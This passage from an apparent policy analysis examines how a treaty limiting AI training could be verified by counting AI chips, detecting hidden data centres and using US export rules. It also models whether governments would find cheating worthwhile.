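| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Inspectors who counted only HBM would miss half of these chips. Huawei designed the 950PR for one stage of inference, but its rated 8-bit speed is about half that of an H100, so 750,000 of them would match about 375,000 H100s on that measure. A registry that defined AI chips by their HBM would leave out the 950PR.

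Records from foreign suppliers will also become less informative. A teardown of the 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026 and then rely more on two Chinese companies, SMIC for processors and CXMT for memory. Inspectors would need access to both. If China stayed outside the treaty, other governments would have to use estimates like Epoch AI's, which have errors of hundreds of thousands of chips.

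### Custom chips

Google and Amazon design AI chips largely for their own data centres, so there are few public sales to count. Google does not publish how many TPUs it has. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending on them from statements by Broadcom, which arranges their production, and divides that by an estimated price. The result is almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a confidence interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. That interval is 1.4 million wide, which is more than the untraced million. Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips.

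These errors would be among the easiest to remove, because Google, Broadcom and TSMC all keep records of the same chips, and inspectors could compare them. Inspectors would need to compare them often, since Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total. Google also planned to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic in 2026, so the registry would have to record those chips' new owners.

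### Gaming cards

Epoch AI's sales data leave out gaming GPUs, even though some AI developers use them. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave consumer GPUs out of their analysis and say further research should determine whether these chips could be used to break an agreement.

Gaming cards could matter to the count. If each did a tenth of an H100's work in training, ten million of them would match a million H100s. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take 290,000 cards, which would be very hard to buy, house and connect unnoticed. A run of 10^24 FLOP in the same time would take only 2,900, and a cheat could buy them from many shops or second-hand.

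The cards' slow connections make such a run less efficient, so the real number would probably be higher. Even so, if a treaty set its limit near 10^24 FLOP, the count would have to include at least large purchases of gaming cards.

### Whether a secret factory could fill the gap

A secret chip factory would not need to produce much. If it got 60 chips from each wafer and 70 per cent of them worked, as in the earlier example, it would need only about 700 wafers to make 29,000 H100s, compared with the 10,000 wafers the example plant processed.

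A plant for frontier AI chips would be difficult to build covertly because of its size and complexity. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert plant infeasible today and expect it to remain so in the coming years.

However, a cheat might settle for slower chips. SMIC makes Huawei's processors without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so controlling those machines would not rule out a secret plant. An Ascend 950 contains two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each. If half the dies worked, a wafer would yield enough dies for about 36 chips, and matching 29,000 H100s would take some 1,600 wafers. The plant would still need older lithography machines and many other tools, and somebody would have to package the chips and supply memory for them.

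Most cheats would find it much easier to take chips from an existing factory. A plant that processed 100,000 wafers a year would have to hide only 1.6 per cent of its output to supply those 1,600 wafers. This is a reason to put inspectors inside known factories before spending much on the search for secret ones.

Secret factories could become more practical if a treaty had to lower its threshold, since a violator would then need fewer or simpler chips. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect a secret factory to remain larger and easier to find than the cluster its chips would fill. They recommend tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, to make a secret factory harder to equip.

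### What company records would add

Companies already know much of what is uncertain in the public data. Nvidia knows how many chips it has shipped, and cloud companies know what they have installed. A treaty could require them to report this, replacing estimates based on prices and press reports with lists of serial numbers.

| Gap | What a treaty could obtain | What might still be missing |
|---|---|---|
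| Chips sold before the registry | Makers' shipping records and owners' asset lists | Chips resold without records |
| Smuggled chips | Export records, and declarations under an amnesty | Chips whose owners stay silent |
| Chinese production | Records from Huawei, SMIC and memory makers | Output that the companies and the state hide together |
| Custom chips | Exact figures from designers and manufacturers | Probably very little |
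| Gaming cards | Makers' totals and reports of large orders | Small purchases and second-hand sales |
| Secret factories | Sales and maintenance records for equipment | Plants with equipment from outside the treaty |

Some of this would be possible without a treaty. CNAS (2025) recommends that the US government require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership for controlled chips. Epoch AI has also begun to track the processors, memory and packaging that chip designers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). With the suppliers' actual figures, inspectors could check a chipmaker's declaration against records the chipmaker did not write.

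Company records are most reliable when the buyer and seller have no shared reason to lie. A state that controls the factory, the data centre and the customs office can make all three sets of records agree, so its records are the least reliable. Inspectors would have to check such a state's declaration physically at each stage, and chips it had bought or made before the inspectors arrived might never appear in the records.

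### How much error each threshold allows

How much error is tolerable in the chip count depends on the smallest number of chips that could complete a forbidden run. The table assumes 40 per cent utilisation and compares that number with the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

| Threshold | Missing H100s needed for a 100-day run | Share of the total | Missing H100s needed for a one-year run | Share of the total |
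|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.0014% | 80 | 0.0004% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 0.014% | 790 | 0.004% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 0.14% | 7,900 | 0.04% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 1.4% | 79,000 | 0.4% |

The untraced million is about 5 per cent of the total, so the public count is not accurate enough for any of these thresholds. For a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a registry would have to account for 98.6 per cent of the world's capacity to rule out a 100-day run on missing chips, and 99.6 per cent to rule out a year-long run. Good company records might achieve this. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the requirements rise to 99.86 and 99.96 per cent, which would be hard to meet if smuggling continued at anything like its recent scale.

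These limits also become stricter as the industry grows. If the world total doubled and the threshold stayed the same, the share of chips that could acceptably go missing would halve. A registry missing one chip in a thousand would omit 20,000 H100s today, too few for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP. After the doubling, it would omit 40,000, which would be enough.

The table assumes the worst case, in which one cheat holds all the missing chips. If 50 unrelated owners each had 20,000 of the million untraced chips, none could reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. But each could reach it in about five months, and a government could pool its companies' chips. A verifier therefore needs to know how many chips might be missing in each country as well as worldwide.

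Proposals differ in how accurate a chip count they would need. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the amount of compute above which each proposal would ban training: 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft, 10^25 in the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10^27 in both Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues. By this measure, the count for MIRI's draft would have to be a thousand times more accurate than the count for Aguirre's proposal.

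Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* would also limit a cluster's speed, to 10^20 and 10^19 FLOP/s respectively, which is the peak 16-bit speed of 100,000 and 10,000 H100s. A speed limit is easier to check with a chip count than a limit on total computation, because a cheat cannot evade it by training for longer. But a cluster just below Aguirre's speed limit could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days at 40 per cent utilisation, so a limit on the total is needed too.

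No plausible registry would be accurate enough for the lowest threshold, 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 290 H100s can reach it in 100 days and would fit in 37 ordinary eight-chip servers. Clerical errors alone would hide that many chips in a registry of tens of millions. Enforcing such a low limit would therefore require finding clusters that appear in no records.

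## Whether hidden clusters can be found

Because outsiders cannot trace roughly a million H100-equivalents, a treaty would need a way to find undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most of the searching to happen when a country joins. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, hidden sites could not grow afterwards, and inspectors would be looking for a fixed stock of older chips.

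The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how large that stock might be under Plan A, its scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly in the late 2020s. The group thinks that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could keep between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This estimate comes from a passage quoted in the discussion under the group's *Additional research for Plan A* (2026). Applied to the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, it would amount to about 20,000 to 280,000. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) puts the share of existing chips that the two governments could locate at 98.5 per cent. The forecasters had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

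### What satellites can see

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and its cooling equipment is what mainly distinguishes the building from a warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how this changes with the size of the data centre.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW). The building might cover only 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which normally serve much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A tall row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to justify further investigation.

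A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1 MW, can use air-cooled chillers, the long boxes that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have on the roof or the ground. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container and needs only the kind of air-conditioning unit found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

Epoch AI also looks for backup generators and electrical substations, and it compares images from different dates to see when builders cleared the land and put on the roof. Thermal images can show whether a site is operating. The company SatVu photographed a bitcoin mine in Texas at a resolution of 3.5 metres and detected heat from its cooling systems and transformers (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*). But a problem for inspectors is that a hot building full of computers, such as a bitcoin mine, may contain no AI chips.

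Analysts who map data centres today get a lot of help from owners' public statements, which the owner of a secret site would not make. In a note quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI concluded that 110,000 Nvidia chips were running at a site because the turbines looked connected, there was little construction around them, and Elon Musk had posted about the project.

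### A classifier and its four misses

The best public evidence on the smallest site that satellites can find comes from a program Joshua Clymer released in 2025 to classify buildings in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it identified every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed the only four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four misses are weak evidence about small sites in general. A program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The test also had no misses between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range.

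Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites the test included, and the perfect score means little without that number. If there were 20, for example, a program that misses 14 per cent of large sites would still have about a 5 per cent chance of finding all 20. They also do not give the rate of false alarms. The test used known data centres, whose owners had no particular reason to hide them, so it is weak evidence about sites built in secret. It does show that software can pick out ordinary large data centres from above, which helps narrow a search.

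The amount of computing power that fits within the 10 MW limit will also grow each year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation AI chips do per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10 MW site could hold about 41,000 H100-equivalents after three years instead of 10,000. In under two and a half years, the 29,000 H100-equivalents needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would draw less than 10 MW. A cheater with only old chips would not benefit, which is another reason to track new ones.

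### How false alarms multiply

A search also has to avoid flagging too many buildings that don't house a hidden cluster. A 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, which Koopmanschap and Barten use, estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, with 70 per cent confidence, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The count above 10 MW is probably too low, because it misses some company-owned and Chinese sites.

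The table is based on one hidden site and a method that always flags it but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the places it examines. Perfect detection is a generous assumption, especially for the smaller sizes.

| Hidden site | Places it could be confused with | False alarms | Chance that a given alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Up to 1,325 data centres | 13 | 7% |
| 1,000 | Up to 30,000 data centres | 300 | 0.3% |
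| 100 | At least a million commercial buildings | 10,000 | 0.01% |

A team that could check one site a day would need about two weeks for the first row and 27 years for the last.

If every government declared its data centres above 10 MW, inspectors could cross those off the list and concentrate on similar undeclared buildings. Declarations would help much less with small sites, since no government is likely to declare every supermarket and cold store.

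### Electricity records

A data centre uses a lot of power at a nearly constant rate, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Electricity companies can see this difference in their records. At 10 MW, though, a data centre's power use resembles that of paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of about 75 MW each.

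A hidden cluster that draws 1 MW can use about as much power as a hotel, a telephone exchange or a refrigerated warehouse, among other sites. At 0.1 MW, the United States alone has millions of sites with similar power use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use would reveal even a site with 5,000 H100s.

Electricity records are therefore more useful for checking a suspicious building than for searching a whole country. If a warehouse uses as much power as a factory, somebody should be able to explain why. But inspectors would have to get the records from the country's electricity companies, and a government that runs both the companies and the secret site could falsify them.

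### Purchases and people

Chip smuggling gives some idea of what purchase records can reveal. Epoch AI points out that detecting smuggling is easier than stopping it, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often uncover the earlier shipments. Journalists have also found many sellers in China, because sellers have to be visible to customers. A New York Times reporter found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell banned chips and spoke to 11 of them.

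A government buying chips for its own secret site would not need to advertise, and Epoch AI expects schemes run by the final user to be harder for journalists to detect. Checks on large purchases can also fail. One $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation, yet Epoch AI lists its 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled. Even investigators who know that chips are missing may not know which building holds them.

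People who work at a site can reveal its address and explain what the chips are for. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to work and note that both have strong precedents. These methods are more useful when more people know about the site. If each employee had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the site each year, a site with 200 employees would have an 87 per cent chance of being exposed within a year, but one with 20 would have only an 18 per cent chance. A government would choose loyal staff and might threaten them or their families, so the real chances could be much lower.

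Interviews raise similar problems. Inspectors need to know whom to interview, and employees need to believe that their government will not punish them for answering. Some proposals also call for tracking where AI researchers work, to detect whether several leave public jobs for no clear reason.

Intelligence agencies can recruit informants and intercept communications without the other government's consent. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, intercepted internet traffic reveals little about training because the chips exchange their updates inside the site. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals have to be close to the building, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion about a site but not to search a whole country.

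| Method | What the inspected state must allow | What inspectors could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nothing | Which large buildings look suspicious |
| Aircraft and drones | Flights through its airspace | Finer detail of a building's exterior |
| Electricity records | Access to electricity companies' data | Whether a building's power use makes sense |
| Purchase records | Nothing if the seller is abroad, otherwise access to company records | How many chips are missing and who bought them |
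| Whistleblowers | Safe ways to report, unless informants leave the country | Where a site is and what it does |
| Interviews | Private access to employees, with no reprisals | Whether employees' accounts agree |
| Ground sensors | Access to the area around the site | Whether heavy equipment is running |
| Intelligence agencies | Nothing | Potentially anything, but they may not share it |

The methods that need no permission would be available even against a cheating government. But they mostly produce leads, which inspectors would have to follow up with a visit. The chemical weapons treaty allows such visits, called challenge inspections, but no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

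### Combining the methods

Using several methods should improve the odds, but by how much depends on whether they tend to fail together. Suppose there is a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents. In this invented example, satellite images have a 50 per cent chance of revealing it within a year, purchase records 40 per cent and whistleblowers 30 per cent. If the methods are independent, so that the failure of one does not make the others more likely to fail, the chance that all three miss the site is:

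0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

The chance of finding it is then 79 per cent, which is much better than any one method achieves.

However, these methods are unlikely to be independent. A government that is careful about how a building looks will probably also be careful about its purchases and staff. Suppose half of secret projects are careless and half are careful, with the chances below. Each method's average is the same as before.

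| Method | Careless project | Careful project | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Purchase records | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Whistleblowers | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| At least one method | 98.5% | 27% | 63% |

The overall chance of detection falls from 79 to 63 per cent. More importantly, inspectors would find nearly all the careless projects but only about a quarter of the careful ones, and governments that are good at keeping secrets pose the greatest threat to a treaty.

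Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and electricity records as independent, because a building that looks normal may still use an abnormal amount of power. That is a good reason to use both. But the cooling equipment seen in satellite images and the electricity use shown in the records both depend on how much power the chips use, so a small or efficient site is harder to find by either method.

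Separate investigations can also find the same evidence. Epoch AI's two lists of alleged smuggling cases, one from each end of the trade, have five cases in common, and counting those cases twice would overstate the evidence.

A lead from one detection method can also make another more effective. A satellite analyst searching a whole country might overlook a building that would look obviously suspicious after an employee's tip. Older images could then show when construction began. An agency that shared its leads quickly might therefore do better than the example suggests, even against a careful project.

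### One hidden site or many

A cheat could try to stay below the detection limit by dividing a project among several smaller sites, but every extra site is another chance to get caught. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres. If each site independently had a 10 per cent chance of discovery, inspectors would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. They could then question that site's staff and trace its suppliers to look for the others.

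This helps explain why MIRI concludes that the available methods together make it "highly unlikely" that a cheat could hide training spread over many small clusters.

Inspectors lose this advantage if a cheat needs only one small site. As algorithms improve and a forbidden training run needs fewer chips, a single site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could eventually be enough. In the same example, the chance of discovery would then fall from 88 per cent back to 10 per cent.

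### Deliberate concealment

The size limits given so far assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to find most unconcealed sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents. They conclude that hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider underwater sites a less likely way to evade a treaty than sites on land, but do not dismiss the risk entirely.

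Sites of this size matter for most of the proposed thresholds. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days and a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days. A site with 10,000 H100s would take ten times as long, so detection is much better suited to enforcing a high threshold than a low one.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 depends on a single public analysis and that the effects of concealment are very uncertain. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can. If so, they have good reason to keep that ability secret, which would make it hard for other governments to know how much protection a treaty gave them.

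Even uncertain detection can discourage cheating. The LessWrong post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* borrows a model from cryptography in which a cheat weighs the chance of getting caught against the penalty. If the penalty were three times what a government hoped to gain, a chance of discovery above one in three should deter it. The careful project in the earlier example faced a 27 per cent chance, so its government would still go ahead unless the penalty were closer to four times the gain.

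## Whether rival governments would accept the system

A penalty deters only governments that have joined the treaty, and joining means letting rivals check their chips. The United States and China are the two governments that matter most. The largest effort to track AI chips so far is American, and its main purpose is to stop China from getting the best ones.

Export controls and a chip count agreed by treaty could use the same serial numbers, customer records and location checks, but the two systems give governments different rights. Under an export control, one government decides who may have the chips and uses the records to catch buyers it has refused. US export law gives China no way to check how many chips American companies hold. Under a treaty, each side would declare its own chips and check the other's, so Chinese inspectors could enter an American data centre on the same terms as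 American inspectors could enter a Chinese one.

### How far export rules resemble a schedule

American rules already sort chips by performance and impose obligations based on quantity, much as the chemical weapons treaty does with chemicals. The newest is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency. It is an "interim final rule", which binds companies immediately while the agency takes comments and considers changes. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and comments close on 19 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

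The rule is about renting. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still use them in data centres in other countries. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if they know that it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo. "Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which BIS calculates for each chip and then adds up:

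TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000, and a TPP of 12 million equals 750 H100s. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* reports the same number from TechCrunch. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days and just under 10^25 in a year.

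| | Chemical weapons treaty | US export rules |
|---|---|---|
| What the tiers depend on | Danger and industrial use | Chip performance and destination |
| Example of a quantity threshold | 1 tonne a year of thiodiglycol | 12 million TPP of rented computing power |
| Evidence about the customer | End-use certificate from the buyer's government | Checks on ownership by the seller and the data centre |
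| Who checks | International inspectors | US officials and the companies themselves |
| Whose stocks count | Every member's | Those of foreign buyers and data centres |

Some details of the BIS rules would be worth copying into a treaty. BIS adds together "linked data centers", which share work over a network, so an operator cannot escape the threshold by splitting a cluster between two buildings. A change of use also needs a licence, even if the chips have not moved. If a foreign data centre will not or cannot supply enough information about its customers, the exporter is presumed to know of a violation, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

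A determined customer could still get around the threshold. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of 42 unconnected data centres would have 29,400, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days. Training one model across all the data centres might make them count as linked, but somebody would have to notice that the separate rentals belonged to one project.

The rule also exempts computing power for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. A recommender system and a chatbot can run on identical hardware, so counting a customer's chips is not enough to determine whether the customer qualifies. Even this export rule therefore depends on information about how the chips are used.

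An earlier American rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, looked even more like a schedule. It put countries in three groups, as Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes. The United States and 18 allies could have unlimited chips, BIS would by default refuse exports to 23 embargoed countries and Macau, and every other country would get a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 49,000 H100s. BIS never enforced the rule, and the November rule formally rescinds it. Its tiers depended largely on how much Washington trusted each country, whereas the chemical schedules apply the same limits to every member.

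Congress may add another tier. In January 2026 a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill with two thresholds of chip power, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The bill would require an export licence for chips above the lower threshold and ban the sale of chips above the higher one to countries of concern.

The November rule might not last in its present form. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was a service outside its export rules, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority to such services, which has not become law. WilmerHale therefore doubts whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

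### Bills to require location checks

The Chip Security Act would require most of the location information that a treaty body would want about exported chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a location signal from the chip, an inspection, or a statement by the company.

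Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's text calls only for "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips before they arrive. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but nuclear and chemical inspectors give short notice for this reason.

The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives apparently disagreed in private. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account.

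Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the annual defence bill. The measures had not yet become law, but they probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Before the vote, Nvidia announced that its "neocloud" customers outside the United States, smaller companies that rent out AI chips, would have to install software that can track the chips' location for US government audits.

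The committee's requirement for a location mechanism applies only to chips in foreign countries, so it would not cover the chips that American companies keep at home. These companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, and a count of chips under a treaty would have to start with their domestic chips.

### The H20 dispute

China's government had objected to tracking long before Nvidia announced its software. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, a slower chip Nvidia made for China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also claimed that American experts had said the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature.

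Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In a blog post a few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they also had no kill switches or spyware, and argued that such features would give hackers a weakness to exploit. The regulator published no technical evidence with its summons, but Nvidia could not easily prove its denial, because a chip has billions of transistors and runs low-level software that Nvidia controls.

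A location check only needs a signed reply from the chip, whereas a kill switch stops the chip from working. But both could arrive in the same software update, and a Chinese operator who had to accept updates from Nvidia, an American company, would have to trust that they did only what the company claimed.

Avellar and Grunewald rate remote location checks as "not invasive" and on-site inspections as "invasive". A government worried about sabotage might consider the location checks more invasive, because tracking software stays on the chip and communicates with someone abroad all year, while an inspector reads some serial numbers and leaves.

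### Why one tool may not serve both purposes

The two systems also use the same information differently. Suppose a Chinese company has 50,000 AI chips, 5,000 of them smuggled. A treaty body would want all 50,000 serial numbers for a complete count. American investigators could use the serial numbers of the smuggled chips to trace which reseller diverted each one, prosecute the people involved and cut off the route. The company would therefore have a strong reason to declare only 45,000, and the Chinese government might have a reason to let it.

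A treaty could forbid using declarations as evidence in export cases. This would be a real concession by the United States, which would have to ignore evidence of crimes under its own law, and Congress has been moving in the opposite direction.

Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to test methods that could later support an international agreement. This is plausible for the engineering, since years of use would show how often location checks fail, what they cost and how people cheat. But over the same period, Chinese officials could come to associate the checks with losing access to chips.

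A treaty would probably have to separate the tool from the American system for both sides to accept it. Each government could operate some of the servers that time the chips' replies, and both could inspect the software before anyone installed it. Chinese chips would need the same mechanism as American ones. Owners could also send randomly chosen chips to a neutral site, a step that would require no new software. All of these measures would take time, and some would require Nvidia and Huawei to show their designs to a foreign government.

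### Who would give up what

The United States and its allies control most of the supply chain, so counting chips at the factory would suit them in some ways. A threat to cut off supplies would worry China more than the United States, which would be hard to cut off from Nvidia, an American company. China would therefore have less reason to accept a treaty that relied mainly on this penalty.

TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan, which would complicate the count further because China claims the island and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Nuclear inspections offer a model for handling this. The IAEA has monitored Taiwan's nuclear facilities for decades under an arrangement that includes the United States, even though Taiwan is not a member of the agency.

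The control is also weakening. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s as they tried to develop their own chips, though he thought they were many years behind. Another bill attached to the defence bill would require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted chipmaking machines in China. If Chinese factories replaced foreign machines in response, foreign suppliers would hold fewer of the sales and maintenance records that could help inspectors find an undeclared plant.

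American companies would receive most of the routine inspections. If inspectors picked 6,000 chips at random in proportion to computing capacity, about 4,300 would belong to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which together hold 71 per cent of capacity. About 600 would be in China, which has received an estimated tenth of capacity. Those checks might be more sensitive. China would also have to open its chip factories, and inspectors who learned how many working chips each wafer yielded could tell how well American export controls were working.

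Both sides could gain from the exchange. The United States would no longer have to rely on estimates of Chinese production that may be wrong by half a million H100-equivalents. China would get evidence about how many chips are available to the American companies that lead in AI.

#### Military data centres

Neither government is likely to give the other free access to a military data centre. But if the treaty exempted these sites entirely, a government could move 29,000 H100s to a base and secretly train whatever it liked.

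A treaty could instead give each military a small quota of uninspected chips. If the treaty limited training runs to 10^26 FLOP, the quota would have to be below about 1,600 H100-equivalents across all military sites to rule out a forbidden run within a year, under the most cautious assumptions. Defence ministries would probably want far more chips than that, and even a quota this small could allow a run over the limit if the chips ran for several years.

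For larger military holdings, inspectors could stay outside the building, count the chips going in, and require the military to return broken ones. They would then know how many chips were inside but not how they were used. They would learn more if the military let them examine randomly chosen racks, with sensitive equipment covered as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Inspectors might accept covers over screens and cables, but they could not count the chips in a covered rack.

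#### Countries outside the treaty

A country that refused to join could keep the chips it already had, rent out computing power or help smugglers. The November rule shows how the United States might respond. It requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that they will be diverted. Shipments are exempt if the recipient is American-owned and the supplier files monthly reports. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

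Such pressure may already be producing something close to a national registry in Malaysia. The country's trade minister has announced that data centres will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

If China also joined a treaty, a country outside it would have few places to buy advanced chips. If China stayed out, it could supply other non-members with Huawei chips. The count would miss those chips, and the gap would grow with China's production. American pressure on importers might then just lead them to buy from China instead.

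### When cheating pays

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday of Berkeley, who proposed the hardwired pause, treat compliance as a repeated game. Each government keeps its promise because the other would resume training if it discovered a violation, so neither has to trust the other's good intentions.

An invented example shows how this works. Each cell gives the value of one year to the United States first and to China second.

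| | China pauses | China trains |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| United States trains | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the game lasted one year, both sides would train, because training is worth 5 instead of 3 if the other side pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if it does not. Each would get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had paused.

In a repeated game, cheating has a later cost. Suppose the other side ends the pause for good once it detects a violation. The cheat gains 2 a year until then and loses 2 in every year afterwards. Each government also counts next year's payoff as worth somewhat less than this year's, by a weight *w*. Cheating pays if the yearly chance of detection is below:

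(1 − *w*) ÷ *w* × (yearly gain from cheating ÷ yearly loss when the pause ends)

With a weight of 0.9, this is 0.1 ÷ 0.9 × 2 ÷ 2, or about 11 per cent. The table shows how this changes with the value of a year of secret training.

| Value of a year of secret training | Detection needed if *w* = 0.9 | Detection needed if *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 25% |
| 8 | 28% | 63% |
| 12 | 50% | Cheating always pays |
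| 21 | 100% | Cheating always pays |

In the earlier example, inspectors had a 27 per cent chance of finding a careful secret project within a year. That would be enough to deter cheating in the first row, but not quite enough in the second. So a modest verification system can work if the gains from cheating are small, which the hardwired pause is meant to ensure.

The argument is weakest where AI might give one side a lasting advantage. A government that expected to win one after two years of secret training would care little what happened to the pause afterwards. If the chance of detection were 27 per cent each year, it would have a 53 per cent chance of finishing undetected.

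False alarms could also end a pause. If inspectors had a 10 per cent chance each year of wrongly reporting a violation, and every report ended the pause, it would have only a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years. Governments could investigate first and respond in stages, but a milder response would deter cheating less. A government that cheated might expect to be forgiven, because both sides would be better off restoring the pause than racing.

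The payoffs in the table may be wrong. A government that believes it will win a race might value mutual training at 4 instead of 1, and would then prefer it to a pause worth 3. Bessent has described the technological lead of American AI companies as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is closer to this view than to the one in the table. A president who expects a successor to abandon the treaty would also put less weight on its future benefits, which is how the last two columns differ.

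### What the two governments have agreed so far

The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI several times in late 2026, but published accounts of their agreements describe no chip counts or inspections. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Officials discussed an emergency mechanism for reporting serious AI incidents to each other, but it was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA (2026). Bessent also expected talks on sharing ways to test advanced AI systems. Shared tests could help define dangerous models in a treaty, but they would not show how many chips either country had.

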